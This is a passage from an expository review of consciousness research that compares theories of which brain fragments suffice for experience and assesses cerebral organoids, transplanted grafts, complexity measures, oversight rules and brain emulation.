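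According to global workspace theory, visual cortex on its own has no experience, whatever feedback it contains, because information in areas disconnected from the workspace can't become conscious. The smallest sufficient fragment would contain the workspace and at least some systems for it to connect. The workspace includes parietal areas as well as the prefrontal cortex, and it depends on loops through the thalamus. It can ignite without input from the senses, as happens when someone recalls a memory with their eyes closed. An isolated hemisphere might therefore qualify if someone managed to wake it. Mudrik and colleagues say that the theory still leaves open how many neurons and areas an ignition must involve, and how much activity in the thalamus it requires.

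Dehaene doesn't think neurons are essential. He says that a phone would be conscious in the workspace sense if its apps could exchange information flexibly to reach a goal, which they can't do at present. On his view, a fragment of a brain matters if it has a certain architecture, and a small artificial system might have that architecture more fully than a large piece of cortex does.

### Higher-order theories

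Higher-order theories hold that a representation is conscious only if the brain also represents or monitors that representation in some way. When someone looks at an apple, their representation of it may guide their hand without being conscious. On these theories, visual cortex alone would not be enough for experience, because it might represent the apple without anything monitoring that representation.

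Stephen Fleming explains in Mudrik and colleagues that these theories differ on what the monitoring contributes. In sparse versions, the visual system supplies the content of the experience, and the higher-order system only tracks how reliable the signal is. In rich versions, the higher-order state determines the whole experience. When the woman with the green light loses her visual system but the rest of her brain keeps receiving its usual signals, a sparse theory implies that she no longer sees green, because the visual representation is gone. A rich theory implies that she may still see green, in which case she isn't mistaken and the visual system was never part of the smallest sufficient fragment.

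In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau defend a version of higher-order theory called perceptual reality monitoring. The higher-order mechanism must distinguish between sensory activity and activity that the brain generates itself, as in imagination, and between meaningful signals and noise. It must also send its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. A fragment that met these conditions would contain a large share of a mind. It could lack several senses, language or muscle control, but it would have to be able to reason about what it perceived.

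Nobody can yet mark the boundaries of such a fragment on a brain scan. Fleming expects the relevant states to belong to a network rather than one region of the prefrontal cortex, which also makes his proposed test of the theory difficult. The test is to inactivate the higher-order system and see whether people still say they are aware of what they see, but researchers would first need to know what to inactivate.

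### The brainstem and the body

Mudrik and colleagues acknowledge that all the theories they compare concentrate on the cortex. On the rival view that experience begins in the brainstem, a copy of the cortex would lack an essential component, however large it was and however accurately an engineer replayed its arousal signals. In 2007, Björn Merker, a leading defender of this view, described children born with almost no cortex who are awake at times, smile, and respond to people around them. If these children have experiences, the upper brainstem and nearby structures may be enough for a simple kind of experience, with the cortex adding detail. Their behavior is better evidence than anything an isolated fragment could provide, but the brainstem might produce smiles without feeling, and many of the children have some remaining cortex.

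Anil Seth suggests that the body may also be essential. He describes perception as the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, including signals from inside the body, and suggests that emotions are guesses about the body's condition. In his account, the brain makes these guesses to help keep the organism alive. He offers this framework as a set of tools for explaining experience, not as a list of sufficient conditions, but he also thinks that consciousness may be limited to living systems. If so, the smallest sufficient fragment might be a set of brain systems together with the body they regulate. A copy that only received recordings of bodily signals might not be enough, because it would not be regulating a body.

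A theory that ties consciousness to a part of the brain can be applied to a copy only if it specifies which properties of that part matter. Doerig and colleagues raise this problem for theories about the thalamus and cortex, and illustrate it with a scan of a person who lives a normal life despite a greatly reduced brain volume. Theories about the brainstem face the same problem, because naming the brainstem doesn't specify which causal relations a copy must reproduce.

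### How integrated information theory picks out a fragment

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) has the most explicit rule for deciding which fragments of a brain have experience. Its supporters start from properties they consider essential to every experience, such as unity and definite content, and derive the requirements a physical system must meet to have experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version. In it, system integrated information (φₛ) determines which sets of components have experience, and Φ measures how much experience each of those sets has.

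Both quantities depend on comparing a system before and after a cut. To find φₛ, a theorist holds everything outside the system fixed in its current state and calculates how strongly the system's own state determines its next state. The theorist then divides the system into parts, replaces the signals between them with noise, and calculates how much weaker this effect becomes. The value of φₛ comes from the cut that weakens the effect least, after adjusting for the number of connections each cut affects. The theorist does a similar calculation for the previous state and uses the lower of the two results.

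The pair C and D in the four-component brain makes a convenient example. C turns on if B or D was on, and D takes the opposite of C's previous state. Suppose that B is off, C is on and D is off. Both C and D are then certain to be off at the next step. If all four states of the pair had been equally likely to begin with, this outcome would have had a probability of ¼, so the pair's information about its next state is

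1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2.

If we cut the connection from C to D, D becomes random. The probability of the correct next state falls to ½, and the loss is

1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1.

Cutting the connection from D to C causes the same loss. Since every cut causes a loss, φₛ is greater than zero. A and B do not form such a loop, because A affects B but B does not affect A directly. A cut that blocks only signals from B to A changes nothing, so φₛ is zero for this pair.

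The result for C and D also depends on B, which is outside the pair. When B is on, C comes on regardless of what D does, and φₛ falls to zero. This happens at one in every three steps of the brain's normal cycle. But the calculation holds B fixed whether its value comes from a living brain or a recording, so a replayed boundary would not reduce a fragment's own φₛ.

### The exclusion rule

A system usually contains many overlapping sets of components with a φₛ above zero. According to IIT's exclusion rule, a set has experience only if its φₛ is higher than that of every other set that overlaps with it. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, in which one pair has a φₛ of 0.17, the whole trio has 0.13 and one member of the pair has 0.06. Under this rule, only the pair has an experience, and the trio and the single unit have none of their own.

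This table applies the rule to a brain with two halves, using invented numbers and assuming that connecting the halves doesn't change the φₛ of either one.

| Connections between the halves | φₛ of each half | φₛ of the union | What has experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | Each half separately |
| Sparse | 2 | 1 | Each half separately |
| Dense | 2 | 3 | Only the union |

Once the halves are densely connected, neither has an experience of its own, although each still has a φₛ of 2. If a surgeon cut the connections, there would be two experiences again. So on this theory, we can't infer what an isolated fragment experiences from what it experienced inside the brain, because it may have had no experience of its own until it was disconnected.

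This conflicts with organizational invariance. Suppose an engineer makes two copies of the left half with the same rules, in the same state and with the same inputs. One is isolated, and the other has dense connections to a right half. Considered as fragments, the two copies are isomorphs, so the principle implies that either both have the same experience or neither has any. IIT implies that only the isolated copy has an experience of its own. A defender of the principle might restrict it to systems that aren't parts of larger conscious systems, but then it would not apply to most of the fragments in a living brain.

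The better-known conflict is about computers. On Chalmers's account, an ordinary computer could in principle implement the CSA of a whole brain and have the same experiences. Under IIT, what matters is the causal structure of the computer's physical parts, at whatever scale gives the highest φₛ. A processor that updates millions of simulated neurons by passing their values through a few shared circuits has a very different causal structure from a brain. Mudrik and colleagues report that supporters of IIT conclude that a computer could recognize scenes and act on them as people do without consciously seeing anything. However, *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that both IIT and recurrent processing theory allow nonbiological systems to have experience if their network structure is right.

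Melanie Boly and other supporters of integrated information theory expect Φ to be highest in the back and central parts of the human cortex, where neurons form layered grids. They expect the cerebellum to break up into many small modules with minimal Φ, even though it contains most of the brain's neurons. They also think that a silent neuron can contribute to experience if it is ready to respond. A quiet but awake piece of posterior cortex might therefore have experience. The same piece would not have much experience in the slow-wave state of an isolated hemisphere, because slow waves break the cortex up into many small systems.

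These expectations rest on anatomy and indirect evidence, not on calculations of φₛ. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues explain in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that the value of φₛ depends on how one divides matter into components, which states one distinguishes and how long a time step lasts. Under the theory, researchers should use the choices that give the highest values, but nobody has done this for a real physical system. Researchers have measured only proxies, and the most successful one, the perturbational complexity index, fits several other theories just as well. If IIT is true, applying it would settle which fragments have experience, but researchers can't yet do that for even a single slice of cortex.

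### The small network argument

If recurrence is enough for experience, then two neurons that excite each other have some experience, because they form a recurrent system. Few people would call such a small network conscious, but Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, argue that many theories imply that networks like this are conscious, because a handful of units can meet the conditions they set. Three connected neurons can fire in synchrony. Seven can hold a competition in which one signal wins and stabilizes, with three neurons competing, three supplying their input and one regulating the process. Nine can score highly on a measure of complexity that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed before IIT.

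A chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbors, seems no more likely to be conscious than a chain of three, so requiring more neurons doesn't seem to repair the theory. Requiring attention doesn't help much either, since a few more cells can provide the extra input it needs. Nor does requiring cognition, because a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2. Doerig and colleagues add that if some further requirement does rule out the small networks, it may explain more about consciousness than the theory's original mechanism.

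Supporters of IIT accept the conclusion that Herzog and colleagues find absurd. According to *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, these supporters grant some consciousness to a photodiode, a thermostat and even a proton with its three quarks. Tononi replies to critics that common sense is often wrong and is a poor guide here. That is a fair point, but no experiment can check the claim that such simple systems are conscious, since nobody knows how to tell a conscious state of a photodiode from an unconscious one.

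Anyone who accepts that small networks can have experiences must also explain why a person doesn't contain billions of experiences. Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if two conscious three-neuron networks were connected. They might form one consciousness, remain two, or produce new coalitions with their own experiences. IIT's exclusion rule gives a definite answer once the values of φₛ are known. Local theories such as Zeki's and Lamme's have no comparable rule, so they don't determine how many experiences there would be.

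Michel and Lau deny that higher-order theories count very small networks as conscious. They argue that a few nodes arranged in a hierarchy can't distinguish perception from imagination and pass the result to a general reasoning system. Doerig and colleagues had warned that a theory which excludes small networks by describing a complex human process may give us no way to tell which other systems are conscious. Michel and Lau answer that any system with the right functions would qualify in principle, though its hardware might have to be so brainlike that it was practically biological. This is the most convincing reply to the argument, but it means that the smallest part of a brain sufficient for experience would be very large. Naccache (2020) maintains that workspace theory can exclude small networks too. Dehaene's phone example suggests that it would have to do so by considering how flexibly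 a system shares information, since even a tiny network can broadcast a signal to all its members.

The small network argument resembles the objection to cortex in a jar. Scientists learned that recurrence matters by comparing seen and unseen images in brains that were otherwise working normally. Such comparisons can identify a core correlate, the feature that differs between the two conditions. Two neurons that excite each other have this feature but lack the background that both conditions shared. Herzog and colleagues think recurrence may well be necessary for consciousness, and object only to treating it as sufficient. Finding feedback, synchrony or complexity in a small piece of tissue is therefore weak evidence that the tissue has experience.

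### Tests on whole brains

Rival theorists have begun to agree in advance on experiments that could count against their theories. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published one such test of IIT and workspace theory in *Nature*. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at clearly visible images for different lengths of time. Visual areas and part of the frontal cortex carried information about what people saw, and responses in the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did. But the researchers didn't find the sustained synchrony within posterior cortex that IIT's supporters had predicted. They also found little of the ignition that workspace theory predicts when an image disappears, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features of the images.

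The results make it harder to claim that the prefrontal cortex holds the full content of experience, and they slightly support theories that locate experience further back. They don't show that the back of the brain is enough for experience, because every participant had a complete, awake brain. The experiment could at best help to locate core correlates. Mudrik and colleagues note that tests of IIT have so far examined its predictions about the brain and have not measured Φ itself.

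More tests of the same kind may not settle the matter, because the theorists disagree about which states are conscious. When people fail to notice something in plain view because they are attending to something else, Lamme thinks they see it but can't report it. Boly thinks they may experience some of its simple features, while Dehaene and Fleming think they don't experience it at all. Lamme called the choice between such criteria "almost a matter of taste". An isolated fragment can't report anything, so whether it counts as conscious depends almost entirely on which criterion is used.

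The table assumes that each fragment is intact and in a suitable waking state.

| Theory | Smallest fragment that might be enough | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Zeki's micro-consciousnesses | One specialized visual area | Which background conditions the area needs |
| Recurrent processing | A few visual areas that exchange signals | How many neurons and areas must take part |
| Global workspace | A long-distance network across frontal and parietal cortex, with some of the systems it connects | How widespread an ignition must be |
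| Higher-order theories | A higher-order system, in most versions together with the sensory areas it monitors | Where the higher-order system is, and how much content it supplies |
| Brainstem-centered views | The upper brainstem and nearby structures, perhaps without any cortex | Which properties of the brainstem matter |
| Seth's body-centered view | Brain systems that regulate a living body, together with that body | Whether life is necessary |
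| IIT | Any set of components whose φₛ is higher than that of every overlapping set, possibly only a few units | How to calculate φₛ for real tissue |

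## How much of a brain's organization does a cerebral organoid have?

Researchers grow cerebral organoids to study brain development and disease. Organoids consist of living human neurons that connect to one another and fire, but they have neither the signal-exchanging visual areas that recurrent processing theory requires nor the network across much of the cortex that workspace theory requires. Whether an organoid could be conscious depends partly on how closely its organization resembles a brain's.

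### Growing an organoid

Researchers usually reprogram skin or blood cells from a donor into stem cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell. The stem cells clump into a small ball, which the researchers keep in a liquid that encourages neural tissue to form. Dividing cells then gather around fluid-filled cavities, as they do in an embryo's brain, and produce neurons that move outward, all without anyone placing the cells or wiring them together.

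Cerebral organoids vary a great deal in their organization, as Croxford and Bayne (2024) explain in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*. If researchers add few chemical signals, an organoid develops several kinds of brain tissue, but cell types appear in random places and proportions, and a region may form twice or not at all. With more guidance, the whole organoid can resemble one region, such as the forebrain, thalamus or hippocampus. Guided organoids vary less but are simpler than the regions they model. Researchers can also fuse several guided organoids into an assembloid.

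Organoids are about the size of a pea. They usually contain tens of millions of neurons, at most about a thousandth of the 86 billion in an adult human brain (Wood, Wang and colleagues, *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, 2025). Most have no blood vessels, so oxygen doesn't reach the middle and the cells there die. Early organoids also lacked several important cell types, but researchers can now include immune cells, astrocytes (a kind of glial cell) and inhibitory neurons (The Transmitter, *Human brain organoids come of age*, 2026).

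Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports that one team kept some organoids alive for five years, but a five-year-old organoid is far less developed than a five-year-old child's brain. Wood and colleagues say that the gene activity of organoids matches a fetal brain's up to about 24 weeks after conception and not beyond. That figure may be too low, since Gordon and colleagues reported in 2021 that after 250 to 300 days in culture, organoids reached a stage resembling the period just after birth. But gene activity only indicates which molecules cells are making, and two pieces of tissue can have matching gene activity while their neurons are connected quite differently.

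Even the match in gene activity is imperfect. In 2020, Bhaduri and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of cells from organoids and from developing human cortex. The organoids contained the main classes of cell, but many cells had gene activity that didn't fit any one of the specific subtypes found in the cortex. The organoid cells also showed signs of stress. When the researchers transplanted organoid cells into mouse brains, the stress fell and the subtypes became more distinct, so the conditions in the dish caused at least part of both problems.

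Organoids also lack much of the brain's large-scale structure. They have no cortical folds, as *Modeling neurodegenerative diseases with brain organoids* notes, and their layers are incomplete. In September 2026, The Transmitter's *Polarized cortical organoids mimic brain's regional layout* described organoids whose gene activity shifts from front to back as it does in the cortex during the second trimester of pregnancy. This is a step toward distinct cortical areas, but an adult's visual cortex also has a detailed map of the visual field and connections refined by years of seeing.

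### A resemblance in kind

A cerebral organoid shares its donor's genes but doesn't reproduce the wiring of the donor's brain. Researchers therefore have no original to compare it with, whereas an engineer who builds a partial emulation of a particular brain can check each component against that brain.

Under the definition based on combinatorial-state automata, an organoid would duplicate a fragment of a brain only if its components corresponded one to one with those of the fragment and followed the same rules. An exact match could arise by chance, but this is very unlikely for all but the smallest circuits. Ten neurons have 90 possible connections to one another, so there are 2⁹⁰ possible wirings even if we record only whether each connection exists. If we also ignore which neuron is which, at least 3 × 10²⁰ distinct patterns remain. Some patterns are more common in brains than others,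 so small ones do recur, but an organoid has millions of neurons, and its connections also differ in strength.

No two people have isomorphic brains, but we are confident that other people are conscious because they behave as we do and their brains are similar to ours in the ways that seem to matter. An organoid doesn't behave, so a claim that it has experiences would have to rest on how similar its organization is to a brain's. Anyone making that claim would have to say which similarities matter and how close they need to be.

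Nobody knows how to measure the distance between an organoid's organization and that of a piece of cortex, so Kanai and Ma's result about approximate copies doesn't answer this question. Researchers can at least compare the two directly in mice. ISTA's *Brain and Organoid Side-by-Side* (2026) describes an organoid model of the mouse cortex that one group studied alongside development in living animals. Such comparisons can show which features of the cortex an organoid reproduces, but not which of those features experience depends on.

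The closest living counterpart of a six-month-old organoid is a small piece of fetal cortex, removed and kept alive with no inputs. If the two matched perfectly, the principle of organizational invariance would imply that the organoid has the same experience, if any, as that tissue. But we know even less about the experience of isolated fetal cortex than about that of an isolated hemisphere.

### Spontaneous activity

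The best-known comparison between organoids and infants is Trujillo and colleagues' *Complex Oscillatory Waves Emerging from Cortical Organoids* (2019). They grew cortical organoids on electrode arrays and recorded their activity weekly for ten months. The activity grew stronger and developed into bursts of synchronized waves separated by quiet periods, a pattern that also occurs in the EEGs of premature babies.

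To test the resemblance, the researchers trained a program to estimate a baby's age from features of its EEG, using recordings from 39 premature babies between 24 and 38 weeks after their mothers' last periods. When they gave the program data from organoids older than about six months, its estimates tended to rise with the organoids' true age. The features were summary measures, such as how often bursts occurred and how long the gaps between them lasted, partly because a baby's EEG passes through the skull and an organoid's signals do not. Two very different networks could produce bursts with similar timing. Croxford and Bayne also point out that these organoids were highly simplified, and that the bursts may prepare a brain for cognition without being directly involved in consciousness.

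In *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids* (2025), van der Molen and colleagues in Kenneth Kosik's laboratory recorded individual neurons during spontaneous bursts of activity. Some neurons fired in a fixed order from one burst to the next, while others were more variable. The researchers found similar sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in flat cultures made by separating cortical cells and letting them reconnect. The organoids had never received sensory input, so experience can't have produced the sequences.

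The sequences are better evidence of brain-like organization than burst timing is, because the flat cultures show that not every network of cortical neurons produces them. But deeply unconscious brains also have structured activity. Wood and colleagues quote Kosik's suggestion that an organoid's activity could be a preconfigured state that is "present in the absence of any experience" and ready to encode experience if it comes.

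### Senses and simulated worlds

Some organoids receive signals from outside. Quadrato and colleagues grew organoids for over nine months, and some developed cells that resemble the light receptors of the eye. Light changed the activity of neurons in the tissue. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* includes this work among the studies that have raised the question of organoid consciousness. A response to light is weak evidence of consciousness, since a camera also responds to light.

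In 2025 Kim and colleagues fused four organoids, resembling sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex, into a model of the whole pathway that carries pain signals in the body (*Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*). The parts connected to one another on their own. Sergiu Pașca, who led the work, discusses this kind of self-assembly in Carroll's *Sergiu Pasca on What We Can Learn from Artificial Brain Organoids* (2026). When the researchers applied an irritating chemical, neurons along the pathway responded in a coordinated way. Removing a sodium channel without which people can't feel pain disrupted this coordination, and a variant of the channel that causes extreme pain in people made the activity too synchronized.

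The four-part assembloid reproduces some of the causal relations in a pain pathway, but people with damage elsewhere in the brain can have a working pathway of this kind and not mind the pain, or not notice it. The assembloid could therefore reproduce part of what a brain needs to feel pain without being sufficient for any feeling. For example, it has no brainstem to control arousal.

Other experiments make a culture's input depend on its own activity. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues connected about 800,000 human or mouse cortical neurons to a simulated game of Pong. The neurons formed a flat layer on an array of electrodes, so this was not an organoid. Electrical pulses indicated where the ball was, and activity in certain areas moved the paddle. The neurons received a regular signal after a hit and an irregular one after a miss. The rallies grew longer over a session, but cultures that received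 no feedback about their play didn't improve.

The researchers called the culture sentient, roughly meaning that it responded adaptively to its input. This is a claim about behavior, not about whether there is anything it is like to be the culture. The experiment matters for the question of boundaries because the culture's input depended on its own activity. If some of its neurons had misfired, the ball might have gone elsewhere, and the culture would then have received different pulses.

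More recent work has moved from flat cultures to connected organoids. Starr (2026), in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*, reports that three linked organoids learned something that the others in the experiment couldn't. Learning is weak evidence of experience, since very simple networks can learn. Engineers hope to use organoids as computing hardware, but Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, list lifespan, reproducibility, processing power and the connection to electronics among the obstacles.

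### Organoids in living brains

Transplantation gives organoid tissue blood vessels, sensory signals and a body. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues describe implanting human organoids in the part of newborn rats' cortex that handles touch. The rats lacked a normal immune response, so they didn't reject the tissue, and the grafts grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere. Touching the rats' whiskers made some of the human neurons fire. The researchers also made the human neurons sensitive to blue light and gave rats water when they licked while the light was on. After about two weeks of training, the rats learned to lick in response to the light, so activity in the graft could guide their behavior. Human cells placed in the visual system of injured adult rats have also responded to what the rats see, according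 to *From Brain Organoids to Translational Neurology*.

Most of the cortex in these rats was still the animal's own, but in September 2026 a Stanford team, Kaganovsky and colleagues, described mice whose cortex was mostly human. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar and philosopher, and Anil Seth analyze the study in *Xenocortical mice*; one of them served on the study's unpaid advisory board. Farahany and Seth (2026) write that the team used mice with a genetic change that prevented about 98 percent of the cortex and hippocampus from forming. A few days after the mice were born, the team implanted cortical organoids that were 30 to 60 days old. Three months later, in the seven animals they measured, human grafts made up 91.9 percent of the cortical tissue and had connections to the thalamus and other deep structures.

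The mice with grafts could walk, explore and learn. In a Y-shaped maze, they and ordinary mice did better than chance on a task that required them to remember where they had been, while mice with no graft and almost no cortex did not. When the researchers deprived all three groups of oxygen, only the mice with grafts developed an abnormal gait.

These results suggest that the human tissue affects behavior, but they don't show how. The graft might help store memories, or it might help only by preserving the thalamus, which normally loses many cells when the cortex is missing. Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher in Munich, told the Science Media Centre (*expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*) that the study documents the graft's integration well at the anatomical level "but not functionally". He added that the graft's activity resembles that of developing tissue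 more than that of mature cortex.

Farahany and Seth reach a similar view of the graft's activity. Waves crossed the whole graft in about a tenth of a second, as they do in human cortex midway through pregnancy, and the activity looked very different from that of an awake mouse. Farahany and Seth think there may well be nothing it is like to be one of these mice. But theories that locate basic experience in the brainstem imply that the mice could be conscious whatever the graft is doing, because the brainstem is the mouse's own. The mice also spent less time in the center of a dark chamber than either of the other groups. Researchers usually interpret this as a sign of anxiety, but anxiety in the mouse would not show that the graft feels anything.

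The table compares these systems with a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected.

| System | Organization | Sensory input | Arousal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical organoid in a dish | Immature, with incomplete layers | None, in most cases | None |
| Four-part sensory assembloid | Immature, with a chain of regions | Chemicals applied to sensory neurons | None |
| Flat culture playing Pong | A network without cortical layers | Pulses that depend on the culture's own activity | None |
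| Graft in a rat or mouse | Immature, but with blood vessels and links to deep structures | Signals from the animal's senses | Available from the animal's brainstem |
| Isolated hemisphere | Developed within a person, though often damaged | Almost none | Almost none |

### The case against organoid consciousness

Croxford and Bayne argue that organoids without senses or a body are not plausible candidates for consciousness. Researchers have proposed more than twenty theories of consciousness and none has general support, so Croxford and Bayne base their argument on two requirements they think most theories share.

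One requirement is a history of living in a body and interacting with the world. Every brain we know to be conscious has had such a history, including the brains of dreamers, which developed over years of sensing and acting. Croxford and Bayne point to people born with cataracts in both eyes, who have lasting difficulty seeing shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten. People who develop cataracts as adults see normally as soon as they have surgery, even decades later. The visual system seems to need input to develop properly. Croxford and Bayne conclude that the organization consciousness requires would be extremely unlikely to form without feedback from a body.

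This is compatible with the principle of organizational invariance, because it concerns how an organization comes about. The principle implies that once the organization is fixed, its history makes no further difference, so an organoid that was an isomorph of a piece of a child's cortex would have whatever experience that piece had, even if the organoid had never had a body. Croxford and Bayne also suggest that only tissue from an embodied brain could be a genuine visual cortex. Someone who accepts the principle can use the term that way, but the name wouldn't affect what the tissue experiences.

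The argument about development is therefore the one that matters, but the cataract patients only partly support it. They are conscious and can see, though badly. Their brains also received signals from the other senses throughout. The evidence suggests that a brain deprived of input would be poorly organized, but it does not show that such a brain would have no experience. Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that supporters of integrated information theory have no reason to accept the requirement.

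Croxford and Bayne's second requirement is representation. On most theories, an experience represents something, such as a color or the state of the body. They argue that a physical pattern represents something only if a system uses it as a representation. Seaweed on a beach might spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless something treats it as one. Neurons in an organoid produce patterns, but nothing appears to use them as information about anything.

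This argument seems sound for present organoids. If it works, it also counts against many fragments of adult brains. A small circuit from someone's visual cortex would have nothing to use its output once it was in a dish. A larger fragment might contain both the areas that produce a representation and the areas that use it, and an assembloid might eventually contain both too. Whether the argument applies to a piece of tissue then depends on how its parts use one another's signals, which researchers can study.

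### The case against dismissing it

Wood and colleagues consider it premature to confidently deny consciousness in organoids with several regions, including assembloids. Their main argument concerns development. A heart organoid begins to beat when it is mature enough, without anyone teaching it to. A brain organoid consists of human cells following the genetic program that leads to consciousness in a fetus, and scientists mostly remove obstacles to its growth. Scientists once wrongly doubted that brain tissue could develop outside an embryo. Wood and colleagues therefore ask skeptics to explain why consciousness, of all the brain's functions, would fail to appear.

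One answer is that consciousness probably needs much more organization than a heartbeat does. A single heart muscle cell can beat in a dish, so it isn't surprising that a ball of them beats, but hardly anyone thinks a single neuron is conscious.

The isolated hemisphere developed inside a person and completed far more of normal brain development than any organoid has, but it still fell into a state resembling deep sleep once it lost its connections to the brainstem and thalamus. Even an organoid that grew into a perfect copy of a child's cortex would be comparable to such a hemisphere, which probably has little or no experience. A multi-region organoid might develop its own source of arousal, but it would need the right connections between its cells as well as the right cell types. In a fetus, those connections form between regions in fixed positions, and unguided organoids don't reliably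 have such a layout.

Wood and colleagues also stress that organoids are approaching the stage of 24 to 28 weeks, when the thalamus and cortex of a fetus become connected. But a cortical organoid with the gene activity of that stage has no thalamus, so it won't form this connection just by getting older. Researchers would have to add a thalamus, as Kim and colleagues did.

Wood and colleagues are right that missing cell types, blood vessels and regions don't justify saying that organoids will never be conscious. These are practical obstacles, and researchers are removing them one by one. Croxford and Bayne would probably agree, since they accept that science could in principle show that an organoid has what consciousness requires. The two sides disagree more about who has to provide evidence. Croxford and Bayne think precautions are appropriate only when experts reasonably suspect consciousness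 on the basis of widely shared assumptions. Wood and colleagues want skeptics to justify their confidence first. That demand is hard to limit to organoids, because nobody can prove that a plant isn't conscious either.

*Integrating neural organoids and AI* concludes that worry about organoids is at best premature, because people generally consider brain tissue removed from adults unconscious, even though it can be larger than an organoid and have mature structure and perhaps traces of memory. The comparison is a good one, because a removed piece of cortex is a fragment of a conscious person's brain. But nobody has tested the assumption that removed tissue is unconscious, so treating the two consistently could equally mean examining that tissue more carefully.

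Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist in Bochum, takes a position between the two. She doesn't think present organoids are conscious, but thinks it conceivable that future ones could be (Weiler 2026, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*). In November 2026 she and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a framework for testing organoids for consciousness.

### Measuring complexity in a dish

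The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is an obvious candidate for a test, because it requires no behavior and no senses. To calculate the score, a researcher turns the response to a pulse into a table of positions and times. Each entry is 1 if the response differs reliably from the activity before the pulse, and 0 otherwise. A compression algorithm then counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the table. If the table has L entries and the count is c, the index is

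PCI = c × log₂(L) ÷ (L × H),

where H depends on the proportion of 1s and is greatest, at 1, when half the entries are 1. Dividing by H corrects for responses that are merely large or small.

For example, a table with 100 positions and 100 moments has 10,000 entries. If half of them are 1s scattered at random, the algorithm needs about 750 patterns and the score is close to 1. If the whole cortex switches on and off together, it needs far fewer and the score is near 0. In 2016, Casarotto and colleagues tested 150 people who either could report what they had experienced, at the time or on waking, or were in states such as deep sleep and anesthesia. A threshold of 0.31, or about 230 patterns in the example, separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error.

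Colombi and colleagues adapted the PCI to flat cultures of rat cortical neurons in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (2021). On their own, the cultures produced slow, synchronized bursts somewhat like the waves of deep sleep. When the researchers added carbachol, a drug that mimics one of the brain's arousal chemicals, the slow activity declined and the spontaneous activity became much more complex, but the PCI rose only moderately. Similar changes raise it much more in slices of cortex and in whole brains.

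The drug partly replaces the arousal signals that a culture lacks, but the cells still could not produce complex responses, so they must have lacked something besides those signals. Colombi and colleagues suggest that the circuit's architecture matters too. A slice keeps some of the wiring that the cortex developed in an animal, while the cells in a flat culture have to form new connections. An organoid is presumably in between, and comparing its response to such drugs with a slice's would help measure how cortex-like its organization is.

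An organoid's score on the perturbational complexity index would not be a measure of consciousness. The index's threshold of 0.31 comes from scalp recordings, in which each position reflects the combined activity of millions of neurons across several centimeters of cortex. An electrode under an organoid picks up only a few nearby cells. A high score in a person reflects interactions between distant areas, but the same score in an organoid might reflect only those between neighboring cells. The score also depends on the number of electrodes, the strength of the pulse and the amount of noise.

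The calibration problem that Cecconi and colleagues raised also applies to organoids, and Croxford and Bayne warn that a threshold borrowed from another system could be too high or too low. Grafts could help a little, because researchers could compare a graft's responses when the animal is awake and anesthetized, and check them against the animal's behavior. Farahany and Seth recommend a range of tests for mice with grafts, including how they respond to unexpected changes in a pattern of stimuli, because no single test is reliable across species. But a graft with a brainstem to wake it is a different system from an organoid in a dish, so a threshold that worked for one might fail for the other.

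### Oversight

Current rules are less strict for organoids in dishes than for transplanted ones. The International Society for Stem Cell Research exempts organoids in dishes from specialized review because it says there is no biological evidence that they are conscious or feel pain. For transplants into an animal's nervous system, its 2021 guidelines call for baseline data on behavior, pilot studies and continued welfare monitoring, and a 2025 update left this unchanged. Farahany and Seth object that the guidelines don't specify which capacities to measure or which findings should stop an experiment. They want independent review before researchers pass certain thresholds, such as more mature grafts, assembloids or a new host species, and standardized reports on each type of animal. A meeting at Asilomar in California in November 2025 recommended a continuing international process and advised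 against early bans. Melloni supports an international body to regulate organoid research.

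## How much of a brain's organization do partial emulations and neuromorphic circuits have?

Unlike an organoid, a computer model could in principle copy one particular animal's brain, but few existing models do. Most combine measurements from many animals and fill the gaps with averages, assumptions and random numbers, so it isn't obvious that they duplicate part of any brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make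 something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

A system emulates a fragment of a brain if it duplicates that fragment in the sense defined with combinatorial-state automata (CSAs). Zanichelli and colleagues set a demanding minimum for emulating a brain, which includes an accurate map of every connection, neurons divided into compartments, connections that can grow and disappear, and interacting systems of chemical modulators. None of the models they rated scored highly on every criterion.

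### From a map to a running model

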